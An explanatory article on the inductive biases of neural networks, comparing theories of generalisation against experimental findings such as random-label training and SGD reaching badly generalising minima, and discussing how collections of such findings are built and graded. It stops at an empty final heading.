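# Collecting findings on the inductive biases of neural networks and using them to test theories of generalisation

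## Inductive bias and the theories that try to explain generalisation

The inductive bias of a learning procedure is whatever leads it to select some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. Neural networks can usually fit their training examples in a vast number of ways, most of which would fail on new examples. Training still tends to produce a fit that generalises, and researchers disagree about why. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, found no satisfactory explanation in the literature and proposed their own. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that mathematical frameworks several decades old already explain most of what puzzles people. To settle such disputes, researchers have begun to gather experimental findings about inductive biases into shared lists and check which theories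 are consistent with them.

### Networks, weights and errors

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, passes through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The output of the last layer is the prediction. A layer of n units that feeds a layer of m units needs (n + 1) × m weights, counting the constants. A toy network with one input, a hidden layer of ten units and one output therefore has 2 × 10 + 11 × 1 = 31 weights.

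Training sets the weights, usually from a random start. The network makes predictions for examples with known answers, a loss function turns the mistakes into a single number, and an optimiser changes the weights so as to lower that number. The simplest optimiser is gradient descent. For each training example it computes a gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives how fast the loss on that example rises as the weight rises. It then averages the gradients and moves the other way:

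new weights = old weights − η × average gradient

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, does the same with a small random batch of examples at each step, which is far cheaper when the data set is large.

The training error is the average mistake on the examples used in training. In practice, the expected error on new examples from the same source matters most, and researchers estimate it with the test error, the average mistake on examples they held back. Isola (2024), in *Lecture 6* of an MIT deep-learning course, splits the test error into the training error plus the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the two. A network that gets 1% of its training images wrong and 9% of new ones has a gap of 8 percentage points.

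A small generalisation gap does not mean that a network performs well. Chatterjee and Zielinski note that the gap is zero before the first training step, when the network is equally bad on training examples and new ones. The other extreme is what Isola calls the filing cabinet, a model that stores each training example with its answer and looks it up on request. It has no training error, but it has no answer for an input it has not stored. Fitting every training example exactly is called interpolation, and when a network interpolates, its test error equals its generalisation gap.

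### Five points and many curves

Suppose the training data are the five points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 5), and the task is to predict y from x. The straight line y = x passes through all of them. So does every curve of the form

y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)(x − 5)

whatever the value of c, because the product is zero at each of the five points. With c = 0 the prediction at x = 6 is 6. With c = 0.1 it is 18, and with c = −0.1 it is −6. All three curves have a training error of zero, and no amount of staring at the five points will show which is right. A sixth point would eliminate all but one of these curves, but a product with six factors then gives a new family that fits all six.

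The set of functions with zero training error is called the version space. A procedure that returns a single function has to choose from this set on some basis other than fit, and that basis is its inductive bias. The bias can be hard or soft. Allowing only straight lines is a hard bias, which Wilson calls a restriction bias, because it rules out every curve. A soft bias allows curves but disfavours them. In Wilson's example, the model is a high-order polynomial, and the training loss includes a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x it multiplies. When the data lie on a line, the procedure settles on that line or very close to it, since the higher powers add to the penalty without improving the fit. If the data bend, the procedure can still fit a curve.

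Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, make a related distinction in terms of probability. They consider which data sets a model could generate if its weights were drawn at random. The model's support is the range of data sets with a probability above zero, and its inductive bias is how the probability is distributed over that range. On this view, the number of weights is not very informative, because two models with equally wide support can have very different inductive biases.

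No inductive bias is right for every problem. If the process behind the five points really had c = 0.1, a preference for straight lines would mislead. By the no-free-lunch theorem, as summarised in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020), any learning algorithm generalises better on some distributions of data and worse on others, so none is completely general-purpose. To explain why networks generalise, we therefore need to identify their inductive biases and say why these suit the problems people give them.

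### Four sources of bias

A network's architecture, its pattern of layers and connections, determines which functions it can express and makes some easier to express than others. A convolutional network, for instance, is a fully connected network with some weights deleted and others forced to be equal. It applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so what it learns about a pattern in one corner carries over to the rest. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) describes this effect as a bias against using location.

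Initialisation is the choice of starting weights. When a network has more weights than training examples, many settings of the weights fit the data, and the one that gradient descent reaches can depend on where it started. In a linear model, for example, the weight on a feature that is absent from every training example keeps its starting value. Practitioners usually draw the starting weights at random from a bell-shaped distribution, whose spread they must choose. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, treat the starting weights as a separate source of inductive bias. They search for good starting weights by meta-learning, which adjusts them until the network can learn any task from a given family in a few steps.

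The optimiser contributes through its rule for changing the weights, its learning rate, its batch size and when it stops. The part of the inductive bias that comes from the training algorithm, rather than the architecture or the data, is called the optimiser's implicit bias because it operates even when nobody has added a penalty to the loss. Published lists categorise the parts of training differently. Geirhos and colleagues list the loss function separately, and *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) has separate entries for early stopping and for regularisation (penalties and similar devices against overfitting). All of these are parts of the training procedure, so they fit under the optimiser.

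Whether training data are a source of inductive bias depends partly on the definition. Bencomo and colleagues define inductive bias as the factors other than the data that influence what a network learns, while Geirhos and colleagues count the training data among its components. The disagreement shrinks when two effects of training examples are separated. First, the examples eliminate functions that do not fit them. This is not bias under the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, although Gordon and desJardins later widened his definition to include it. Second, the examples affect which of the remaining functions training reaches. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a rule that detects grass fits as well as a rule that detects cows, so the photographer has unintentionally made the unwanted rule available. Engineers deliberately change which functions fit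 by using data augmentation, which adds distorted copies of the training examples to eliminate functions sensitive to the distortion. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) lists manipulation of the training data, alongside architecture and algorithm, as a way to introduce bias.

### Six theories and what they rule out

These sources act together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the object of deep-learning theory as a coupled system of representation, training dynamics and statistical selection. Each theory makes this system tractable by concentrating on one part and simplifying the rest. The premises a theory needs to predict anything about a real network, such as infinite width, are its auxiliary assumptions. Experiments can count against a theory only if the theory and its auxiliary assumptions together rule out some result.

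Capacity bounds come from classical learning theory and start from the fact that a function can fit the training data by luck. As Isola explains, this is more likely when there are more candidate functions and less likely when there are more examples to get right. Uniform convergence formalises this idea. Given enough data for the size of the class, training error and expected error are close for every function in it at once, so the gap is small whichever function training picks. For a class of N functions and n examples, with errors between 0 and 1, the gap is at most √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n) with probability at least 1 − δ. A million functions, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 give a bound of about 9 percentage points. For infinite classes, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, takes the place of ln N. The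 theory rules out a large gap when capacity is small relative to the data. But a class that can produce all 2^1000 labellings of 1,000 examples with two labels has a bound of at least 59 points, which is more than the 50% error rate of random guessing. Small capacity can therefore explain a network's small gap only if the same network could not fit arbitrary labels, which is why experimenters began training networks on random labels.

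PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace the size of the class with a weighting of its members. Before seeing the data, one assigns each function f a prior probability P(f), and in the simplest version ln(1/P(f)) replaces ln N. If the prior halves for every extra bit of description, a function that takes 1,000 bits to describe and fits 50,000 examples has a bound of about 8 percentage points on its generalisation gap, however many other functions the network could have expressed. The general theorem applies to a probability distribution over solutions, and its bound grows as that distribution moves away from the prior. This connects PAC-Bayes to an older idea about flat minima, which are places in weight space where the loss is low and stays low when the weights shift a little. A flat minimum allows a wider distribution, which can give a smaller bound, and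 its weights can be written down with less precision. PAC-Bayes is a theorem and rules out only gaps above its bound, up to the stated probability of failure. The flat-minima hypothesis is easier to refute, because it would be contradicted if, among networks that fit the same data, the sharper ones consistently generalised better. It also needs a careful definition of flatness, because in many networks multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the measured curvature but not the function.

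Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied what happens as a network's hidden layers become infinitely wide. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The neural tangent kernel measures this by how much a training step on one input shifts the output at the other. In an ordinary network, the kernel changes as the weights change. They proved that in the infinite-width limit it stays constant throughout training and depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the spread of the starting weights. The course of training can then be solved exactly, and *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) uses this to link deep learning to kernel regression, a classical statistical method. With a squared loss, the error along each of the kernel's principal patterns shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is training time and λ is the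 strength of the pattern in the kernel, so the network learns strong patterns first. A constant kernel rules out feature learning, in which training on the labels changes which inputs the network treats as similar. If a real network's kernel changes substantially during training, the theorem still holds, but the limit does not describe that network.

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, and in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) try to explain generalisation through this many-to-one map. They argue that weights drawn at random yield simple functions vastly more often than complex ones. They support this with a bound from algorithmic information theory, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b), where K(f) approximates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants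 that depend on the map but not on f. With a = 1 and b = 0, a function of complexity 20 appears at most about once in a million draws, and one of complexity 40 at most about once in a trillion. The bound gives only an upper limit on probability, so it rules out complex functions that appear often but allows simple ones that are rare. To extend the argument from random draws to trained networks, they assume that SGD samples almost uniformly from the weight settings with zero training error. The optimiser would then play a minor role in generalisation, as it does under the related volume hypothesis, which holds that solutions that generalise well fill far more of weight space than those that generalise badly.

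*Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks* (2024) contrasts the volume hypothesis with a second view, which attributes generalisation to the implicit bias of the optimiser. The clearest result supporting this second view concerns linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. If one such boundary classifies every training example correctly, infinitely many do. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that gradient descent on the logistic loss, with no penalty added, converges in direction to the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training example. Convergence is very slow, with an error that falls as 1/log t after t steps. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), the limit does not depend on the starting weights, or on the step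 size if it is small enough. A run that converged to a boundary with a smaller margin would contradict the theory. According to *Position* (2026), the corresponding sign of this bias in deep networks is a margin, rescaled for the size of the weights, that keeps growing after the training error has reached zero.

The theory of coherent gradients, due to Chatterjee and Zielinski, also concerns gradient descent but focuses on how training examples interact. Each step follows the average gradient across examples, so gradients that agree reinforce one another, and the weights change most in ways that help many examples at once. Removing a single example would barely alter such changes, and procedures with this kind of stability generalise. Chatterjee and Zielinski give the example of a linear model with six weights and four training examples. Each example has one feature of its own, and all four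 share the sixth. The average gradient is four times as strong on the shared weight as on each private one, so gradient descent from zero ends at 0.8 on the shared weight and 0.2 on each of the four private ones. For an unseen example with the shared feature, whose correct answer is −1, the model predicts −0.8. Private weights of 1 and a shared weight of 0 would have fitted the training data just as well but predicted 0. The unseen example also has a private feature, whose weight does not change during training; had that weight started at 3, the prediction would have been −3.8. The theory would be contradicted by a network that fits its data from mutually perpendicular gradients, where a step taken for one example does nothing for any other, and still shows a small generalisation gap.

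## How collections of findings are built

Each of these theories rules out at least one result, so testing them against one another requires a shared collection of results. *Evidence Sets* is one attempt to build one. A writer using the pseudonym bayesian_kitten published it on 16 December 2021 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, guided the work as part of a mentoring programme.

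The writer assumed that machine-learning researchers' experience consists largely of good intuitions about inductive biases and a memory of past evidence. Writing the evidence down, with a judgement of how far to trust each piece, would be a first step towards sharing that experience. The list's main uses would be to test theories of inductive bias, since a fully developed theory should explain everything on it, and to refute claims about what kind of AI system a given way of training will produce.

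### From papers to fourteen entries

The writer first chose three areas of the literature: pretraining and fine-tuning, in which a network learns from a large general data set and then trains further on a narrower task; generalisation; and adversarial robustness, which is resistance to inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. For each finding, the writer cited one or more papers, interpreted them, and graded both whether the effect is real and whether it persists as models get larger. The scale grade usually came with a level of confidence. Finally, the writer condensed the findings into fourteen entries of about a sentence each.

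The fourteen entries are based on fifteen graded findings. The writer judged four definitely real, thought nine seemed real, and graded two "unknown". The writer had high confidence about scale for only two findings: that large networks can fit arbitrary labels, and that networks lose their ability at an old task when they train on a new one. The grades are one person's judgement after 60 to 80 hours of exploration, and the writer gave no rule for separating "seems real" from "definitely real".

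The rule for inclusion matters more. A finding went into the set if it seemed to hold up or get stronger as models grow. That suits forecasting the behaviour of very large models, but makes the set less useful for testing theories. A theory that assumes infinite width, for example, predicts that the peculiarities of narrow networks fade as the networks widen. An effect that fades in this way would be evidence for the theory, but the rule keeps it out.

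Some entries also record an explanation instead of an observation. Several of the cited papers found that pretraining on images of fractals, sentences with their words shuffled, or other strange material helps on later tasks about as much as pretraining on natural images or text. The writer took this to support a hypothesis that patterns with no meaning to humans are usually enough for good average performance. The condensed entry is that large pretrained models might rely substantially on surface-level information. Someone could accept all the experiments and still reject that entry, for instance by arguing that the later tasks were too easy to reveal a difference between the two kinds of pretraining. The writer thought the tasks were likely too easy in a related set of experiments, in which trained models still did well on test sentences with shuffled words.

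### Two entries, field by field

The two entries below both concern SGD. One is based on *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2020), which trained networks on random labels before switching to the real ones. The other is based mainly on *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, which compared networks trained by SGD with networks sampled at random. Words in quotation marks are the writer's.

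| Field | Not-always good generalisation | Simplicity prior bias |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* | *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*, and a related paper on flatness |
| Effect and scalability | "Seems real. Seems robust to scaling (medium confidence)." | "Unknown, but major if true. Unknown (low confidence)." |
| Interpretation | A theory that "always predicts convergence to good-generalizing models can be rejected" | "I am skeptical, but admittedly don't have enough background to provide an incisive critique." |
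| Condensed entry | "one can induce selection of the bad-generalizing models" | "SGD might have little-to-no inductive biases" |

The interpretation of the first paper is the most useful part of its entry, because it identifies a kind of theory that the finding eliminates. The writer gave specific reasons to doubt the simplicity prior: two large studies had already cast doubt on earlier generalisation measures, and experiments on matrix factorisation seemed to isolate a strong bias in SGD itself. The condensed list omits these reasons and the grade, and indicates the doubt only with the word "might".

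Condensing made one claim stronger. Some researchers randomly delete some of a network's weights before training, fixing only the share to delete in each layer. The longer discussion describes the resulting subnetworks' accuracies as "close to" those of the full network, but the condensed entry describes their performance as "equivalent". A theorist working only from the short list would be trying to explain a result that the writer had not reported.

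### Corrections from readers

The original post had one more entry, called gradual change bias, which held that a single SGD update does not change a network's decisions dramatically. Its only reference was a conversation with Hubinger, and the writer graded it "unknown" and explained that it had seemed intuitive. A commenter, Gwern, objected at length, citing, for example, a network that scores two actions at 0.4999999 and 0.5000001 and takes the higher-scoring one. An update that moved the scores by less than a millionth could reverse the choice. He also pointed to networks that researchers train to change a great deal after one small update, so that they adapt quickly to new tasks.

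Gwern allowed that the claim might hold for some narrow measure, such as the average change in a small network's outputs. His objection shows that an entry about "change" is too vague to test unless it specifies a measure. Most of his arguments were analogies or special cases, so they do not show how often single updates overturn the behaviour of ordinary trained networks. The writer moved the entry to a section headed "Mistakes" and noted that it was probably not true.

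Gwern also suggested adding grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises suddenly and much later. The writer included it with both grades unknown, so the set contains two entries that don't meet its rule about scale, grokking and the simplicity prior. Another comment cited a 2021 paper on scale and forgetting to dispute the high-confidence grade for forgetting, but the writer left the grade unchanged.

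The writer thought the method might help with inner alignment but would not help designers choose the right objective. Inner alignment is the question of whether a trained system ends up pursuing the objective its designers used in training. The writer also acknowledged that nobody yet knew how well a set of findings would predict anything, and that reading and interpreting papers is hard to automate.

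### What other lists record and leave out

MinghuiChen43's *Awesome Deep Phenomena*, a GitHub list of papers with interesting empirical results about deep learning, is the largest of the comparable lists but has the least information per finding. Ecosyste.ms' page on the list dates it to June 2020, and Context Awesome's page counts 592 resources in ten categories. A typical entry has a title, authors, key words and a short digest, but no grade and no separate field for model size or replication attempts. Some digests keep the "we" of the original paper, so they repeat its claims without independent assessment. One 2024 entry describes a paper on techniques that work at small scale and may fail in larger models, but it doesn't indicate which other entries this would affect.

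Quintin Pope was more selective in the fourth of his round-ups of papers for alignment researchers, which covers sixteen papers on the inductive biases of SGD. He gave opinions on most of them, but no grades. Some of his opinions address scale, which a grade could have recorded. For example, one paper studied networks without the usual preference for slowly varying functions, and Pope wished that its authors had tested them on a language model at least as large as BERT, which dates from 2018. Readers' comments again served as review. One reader objected that a paper's explanation of why flat minima generalise well only restated the question, because it assumed that the minima for training and test data lie close together.

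Pope mainly concluded that SGD has many inductive biases, whereas the simplicity-prior entry in *Evidence Sets* raises the possibility that it has almost none. The evidence for that entry includes none of the sixteen papers Pope collected. Several of those papers found that SGD's noise or its finite steps push the weights towards flatter regions, while the evidence for the simplicity prior concerns which functions the trained networks compute. Both conclusions could be right if weights in flatter and sharper regions often compute the same functions. Such findings will look contradictory in a list that does not specify what each experiment measured.

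Other researchers collect regularities to build a theory on them. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe empirical laws, such as the smooth fall of test loss as models, data and computation grow. They also describe what they call universal phenomena, which recur across architectures and kinds of data. For example, image generators with two different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Simon and colleagues often note what is missing from the findings. They report that large networks trained in different ways develop similar internal representations, but add that the apparent similarity depends crucially on how researchers measure it. They also warn that most large-scale statistics of a network obey no simple law, or do not seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity. A list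 of laws leaves out the quantities for which no law was found, so its length is weak evidence of how lawful networks are in general.

The GenBench taxonomy classifies studies of generalisation in language processing by their motivation, the type of generalisation they test, and how, why and at what stage the training and test data differ. These categories show which kinds of test are rare, but they do not record the results. Public sets of trained networks provide the weights themselves, so researchers can compute a new quantity on them years later and test a theory that did not exist when the networks were trained. They can do this only for the architectures and settings that the makers of the set chose to vary.

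### A proposal to catalogue phenomena with code

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) propose a catalogue of runnable experiments on surprising phenomena that researchers study intensively but that rarely appear in practical applications. Their examples are grokking; double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows; and the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that would do equally well if trained alone. They argue that explaining such phenomena for their own sake has little value, and that the value of the phenomena lies in testing broad theories under extreme conditions.

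Researchers have illustrated the danger of narrow explanations with a deliberately absurd one. They took published examples of double descent and grokking, rounded the networks' weights, and counted how many were prime numbers. In both examples, the count tracked test performance. Someone could therefore claim that prime weights explain two famous findings, although this theory would probably predict nothing else. Theorists could fit an explanation to any fixed list of findings in the same way. If they know every finding in advance, a theory's agreement with the list is weak evidence for it, so the theory must also correctly predict the results of experiments that its supporters have not yet seen.

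Shared code would make such experiments easier to run. Jeffares and van der Schaar say that researchers writing a new paper often have to rediscover or reimplement a phenomenon. They want researchers to establish exactly when a phenomenon arises, including with which kinds of data, architectures and optimisers, and to measure what makes it stronger or weaker. The results would go into shared repositories of high-quality code that others can extend. A theorist could then take an existing experiment, change the network's width or the learning rate, and see whether a prediction fails. A failure found this way would be more informative than one reported in a summary, because the theorist could also check whether an auxiliary assumption caused it.

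The website *Project: Deep Learning Phenomena* collects phenomena with reproducible experiments. Researchers can submit a text file about a new phenomenon or details of a paper related to one already listed.

Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and they accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic networks. Jeffares and van der Schaar would fill a catalogue with phenomena from such cases. Whether a failure there matters depends on how much the theory claims. A failure in a toy network counts much more against a claim that all neural networks generalise for a certain reason than against a claim only about large networks trained in the usual way. A catalogue can help by recording the setting of each experiment precisely, but theorists also have to state in advance which settings they accept as tests.

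### How findings get onto a list

Most lists start from published papers, and researchers find it easier to publish an effect than a failure to find one. Suppose twenty groups look for an effect that does not exist, and each has a 5% chance of seeing it by accident. The chance that at least one sees it is about 64%. If only that group publishes, the list gains a false finding and no contrary evidence. Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend that researchers report negative results, replicate one another's work and register their hypotheses before running experiments. A method that fails to beat its rivals is rarely interesting, but Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that phenomena research has an advantage here, because it can ask questions to which several different answers would be interesting.

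Collectors also select for surprise. MinghuiChen43 collects "interesting" results, and Jeffares and van der Schaar define phenomena by their apparent conflict with expectations. A list built this way contains the failures of older theories and few of their successes. For example, capacity bounds predict that more training data reduces the generalisation gap, but nobody would list the many ordinary experiments in which it did, so those experiments would not count in the bounds' favour. Popularity then magnifies the effect. Jeffares and van der Schaar counted accepted papers at three major conferences in 2024 that mentioned double descent, grokking or lottery tickets, and found 149, 132 and 108 respectively. A paper can mention a phenomenon without studying it, but the counts show where attention goes.

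Informal lists depend more directly on personal taste. In *Favorite / most obscure research on understanding DNNs?*, Hebbar (2022) asked readers of the forum LessWrong for little-known results about deep networks. The only answer came from Pope, who listed first his own post arguing that gradient descent tends to produce general-purpose mechanisms. He said he was not certain the argument was correct.

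Most findings come from small models because they are cheap to train. Jeffares and van der Schaar see this as a benefit, since it lets researchers without large budgets take part. But they also report that grokking has mostly been found on small algorithmic data sets, such as tables of arithmetic, and that the delay before the model generalises usually becomes less extreme as the data set grows. A grade for whether a finding holds at scale is a forecast for any size beyond the largest experiment.

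Ten studies of one data set may look like ten confirmations of a finding, but they share whatever is peculiar about that data set. If models do nearly as well on a popular language benchmark when the words in each sentence are shuffled, the reason may be that the benchmark seldom requires word order. Replicating a finding on different data is therefore more informative than repeating it on the same data. The choice of measure can also mislead. According to work that Jeffares and van der Schaar cite, grokking looks dramatic partly because researchers plot accuracy, and plots of loss are less striking.

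### A template for an entry

Six fields would deal with most of these problems: the setting, the intervention, the size of the effect, replications, the scale tested and known exceptions. The edge of stability, one of the empirical laws that Simon and colleagues list, is a good finding to try them on. It concerns sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives). Cohen and colleagues described the effect in 2021, and Wu and colleagues had seen a sign of it in 2018.

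| Field | Edge of stability |
|---|---|
| Setting | Gradient descent that uses the whole training set at every step, with learning rate η; image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs |
| Intervention | Train again with a different η |
| Effect size | Sharpness rises during training, then stays at or just above 2/η: about 200 for η = 0.01 and about 40 for η = 0.05 |
| Replications | An earlier sign in 2018 and the main experiments in 2021; later theories predicted the path of the weights and closely matched experiments |
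| Scale tested | Three architectures on CIFAR-10 in the plots that Simon and colleagues reproduce |
| Known exceptions | The 2/η plateau is a result for full-batch gradient descent; theorists have yet to extend the full account to stochastic and adaptive optimisers |

To see where 2/η comes from, suppose the loss along one direction is ½ax², where x is the distance from the lowest point and a is the curvature. The gradient is ax, so one step of gradient descent takes x to (1 − ηa)x. With η = 0.1 and a = 19, the multiplier is −0.9, and each step jumps across the lowest point but lands closer to it. With a = 21, the multiplier is −1.1, and each step lands further away. The boundary is at a = 2/η = 20. In a real network the loss is not exactly quadratic, and the growing oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again.

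Jeremy Cohen led the 2021 experiments, worked on some of the later theory and co-wrote the 2026 list. The replication field should therefore distinguish his group's results from independent ones, which a one-line entry would not do. Several other groups have explained parts of the effect, but nobody has explained quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks. Theorists have proved that sharpness rises in deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers.

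The finding is clear evidence that the optimiser influences where in weight space training ends, since a larger learning rate leads to a flatter region. It is weaker evidence about which function the network learns, because sharpness also depends on how the layers are scaled. Simon and colleagues list as an open question why the optimiser's preference for low curvature sometimes improves generalisation. A supporter of the volume hypothesis could accept every field in the table and still think the optimiser plays only a minor role in generalisation.

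## Experiments that change the data, the labels or the starting weights

Sharpness describes where in weight space training ended, but a theory of generalisation has to predict which function the network computes. One way to study this is to train a network twice, changing one thing between runs (the labels, the examples or the starting weights), and compare the outputs on new inputs. If one network generalises well and the other badly, an explanation that applies equally to both cannot be right.

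In a variant of this design, the experimenter trains the network on data that several rules fit equally well, then tests it on inputs where the rules disagree. Fit to the training data cannot explain which rule the network follows, so the test directly measures inductive bias, at least among the rules the experimenter thought of.

### Random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) replaced the label of each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with one of the ten classes at random, and kept the architecture, the optimiser and its settings the same. Without explicit regularisation, a small version of the convolutional network Inception, with about 1.65 million weights, still reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about as good as guessing. With the true labels, and still without explicit regularisation,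 the same network reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy. The generalisation gap was therefore about 14 percentage points with the true labels and 90 with the random ones.

Fitting the random labels took only slightly longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception fitted 95.2% of the random labels without being retuned for the task. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, training accuracy stayed perfect, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

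They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n examples of d numbers each. Their cropped CIFAR-10 images have 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 numbers, so 102,352 weights are enough for the whole training set, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception has. The proof establishes only that suitable weights exist, but their experiment showed that ordinary SGD finds them.

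Random-label experiments undermine capacity bounds more clearly than any other theory. Rademacher complexity, which is related to the VC dimension, measures how closely the best-matching function in a class agrees, on average, with random labels of +1 and −1. If a class can fit every labelling, its complexity is 1, the maximum, and the bound is uninformative. The training error on random labels was close to zero, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that it would have been high if the network had been limited to a simple class of functions.

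Uniform stability fails for a different reason. It measures how much the algorithm's result can change when someone replaces one training example, and it takes no account of the labels. A stability bound small enough to explain the 14-point gap would apply equally to the run with the 90-point gap, where it would be false. The same argument eliminates any measure that has the same value in both runs, including the number of weights. (A bound could instead cover only the functions that SGD actually reaches, a possibility that a later counterexample to uniform convergence addresses.)

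The random-label experiment does not rule out explanations based on measures that depend on the labels or on the learned solution. In a PAC-Bayes bound, a function that fits 50,000 random labels can have a far lower prior probability than one that fits the true labels, which makes its bound looser. The simplicity account is also consistent with the experiment, because random labels have no short description and a network that reproduces them must compute something complex. With random labels the margin could also be smaller, the minimum sharper, and the gradients of different examples less aligned. The neural tangent kernel is the same for both sets of labels in the infinite-width limit, but it could still explain the difference, because true labels can lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues while random labels are spread over many with small ones. The experiment can separate these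 theories from capacity bounds, but not from one another.

The paper's results on explicit regularisation are more mixed than its summary that regularisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small generalisation gap. Removing random crops and the penalty on large weights lowered the small Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only about three points. On ImageNet, removing the regularisers lowered accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%. That is far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, but most engineers would consider an 18-point loss serious. Even with regularisation, the ImageNet network fit 91% of random labels, but AlexNet, an older convolutional network, did not converge on random labels when trained with a weight penalty.

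Zhang and colleagues also tested a popular replacement for capacity, the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). In a linear model with a squared loss, SGD from zero converges to the smallest-norm solution that fits the training data exactly. On a standard set of handwritten digits, this solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. A preference for small norms can explain which solution SGD picks for a given representation of the data, but the norm does not show which representation will generalise better.

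### Starting from weights that fit random labels

A network cannot generalise from random labels. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) asked whether SGD could also reach a solution that generalises poorly when the labels are correct. They made several copies of each training image, blacked out some pixels in each copy, and gave every copy a random label. They trained a network until it fitted these labels, then continued training with plain SGD on the original images and their true labels.

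From the bad start, ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, again reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its test accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 84.8% from an ordinary random start. The same pattern appeared across four architectures and four data sets, with test accuracy falling by as much as about 40 points on CIFAR-100. These results refute any theory on which SGD always finds good solutions. SGD moved a relative distance of only about 0.2 from the bad start, compared with 0.95 from a random start, before stopping at a nearby solution that fitted the true labels.

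A toy version with two well-separated clusters of points shows the problem. Plain SGD found a boundary with nearly the largest possible margin from a random start, but a contorted boundary with a small margin from the random-label start. This is consistent with the theorem that gradient descent approaches the largest margin from any starting weights, because the theorem covers linear classifiers in the limit of endless training, while Liu and colleagues used a nonlinear network and stopped when it had fitted the data. The theorem therefore doesn't justify assuming that starting weights are unimportant in practice.

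Liu and colleagues then added three common techniques to plain SGD, separately and together: data augmentation, a penalty on the squared weights, and momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous steps to each new one. The table gives the average test accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Random-label start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
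| Weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Penalty and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Liu and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation matters far more than people had thought, because it changes the path of training long before the network fits the data. Augmentation and the penalty each recover most of the lost accuracy, which supports this conclusion. Momentum fits it less well, because it is part of the optimiser and penalises nothing, yet it almost closes the gap by itself. It may do so by lengthening the steps. With the momentum fraction of 0.9 that they used, steps in a constant direction become up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times as long. Liu and colleagues note that a few steps with an enormous learning rate might also help plain SGD recover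 from a bad start, and they kept to standard schedules to exclude that factor. It is therefore safer to limit the finding to plain SGD at ordinary learning rates, and not to credit the recovery to regularisation alone.

The experiment is also evidence against the assumption that SGD samples almost uniformly from the weight settings with zero training error, because the starting weights would not matter if it did. Supporters of the assumption can restrict it to random starting weights, from which independent runs tend to generalise about equally well. Those who explain generalisation by the optimiser's implicit bias need the same restriction.

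*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that learning random labels first helped networks train on fresh images under some training settings and hurt under others. It attributes the harm to later layers that had become too specialised. Liu and colleagues reused the same images, so their networks had already memorised mostly wrong answers to them. The "setting" field of any entry should record whether the images were reused or fresh.

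### Shape against texture

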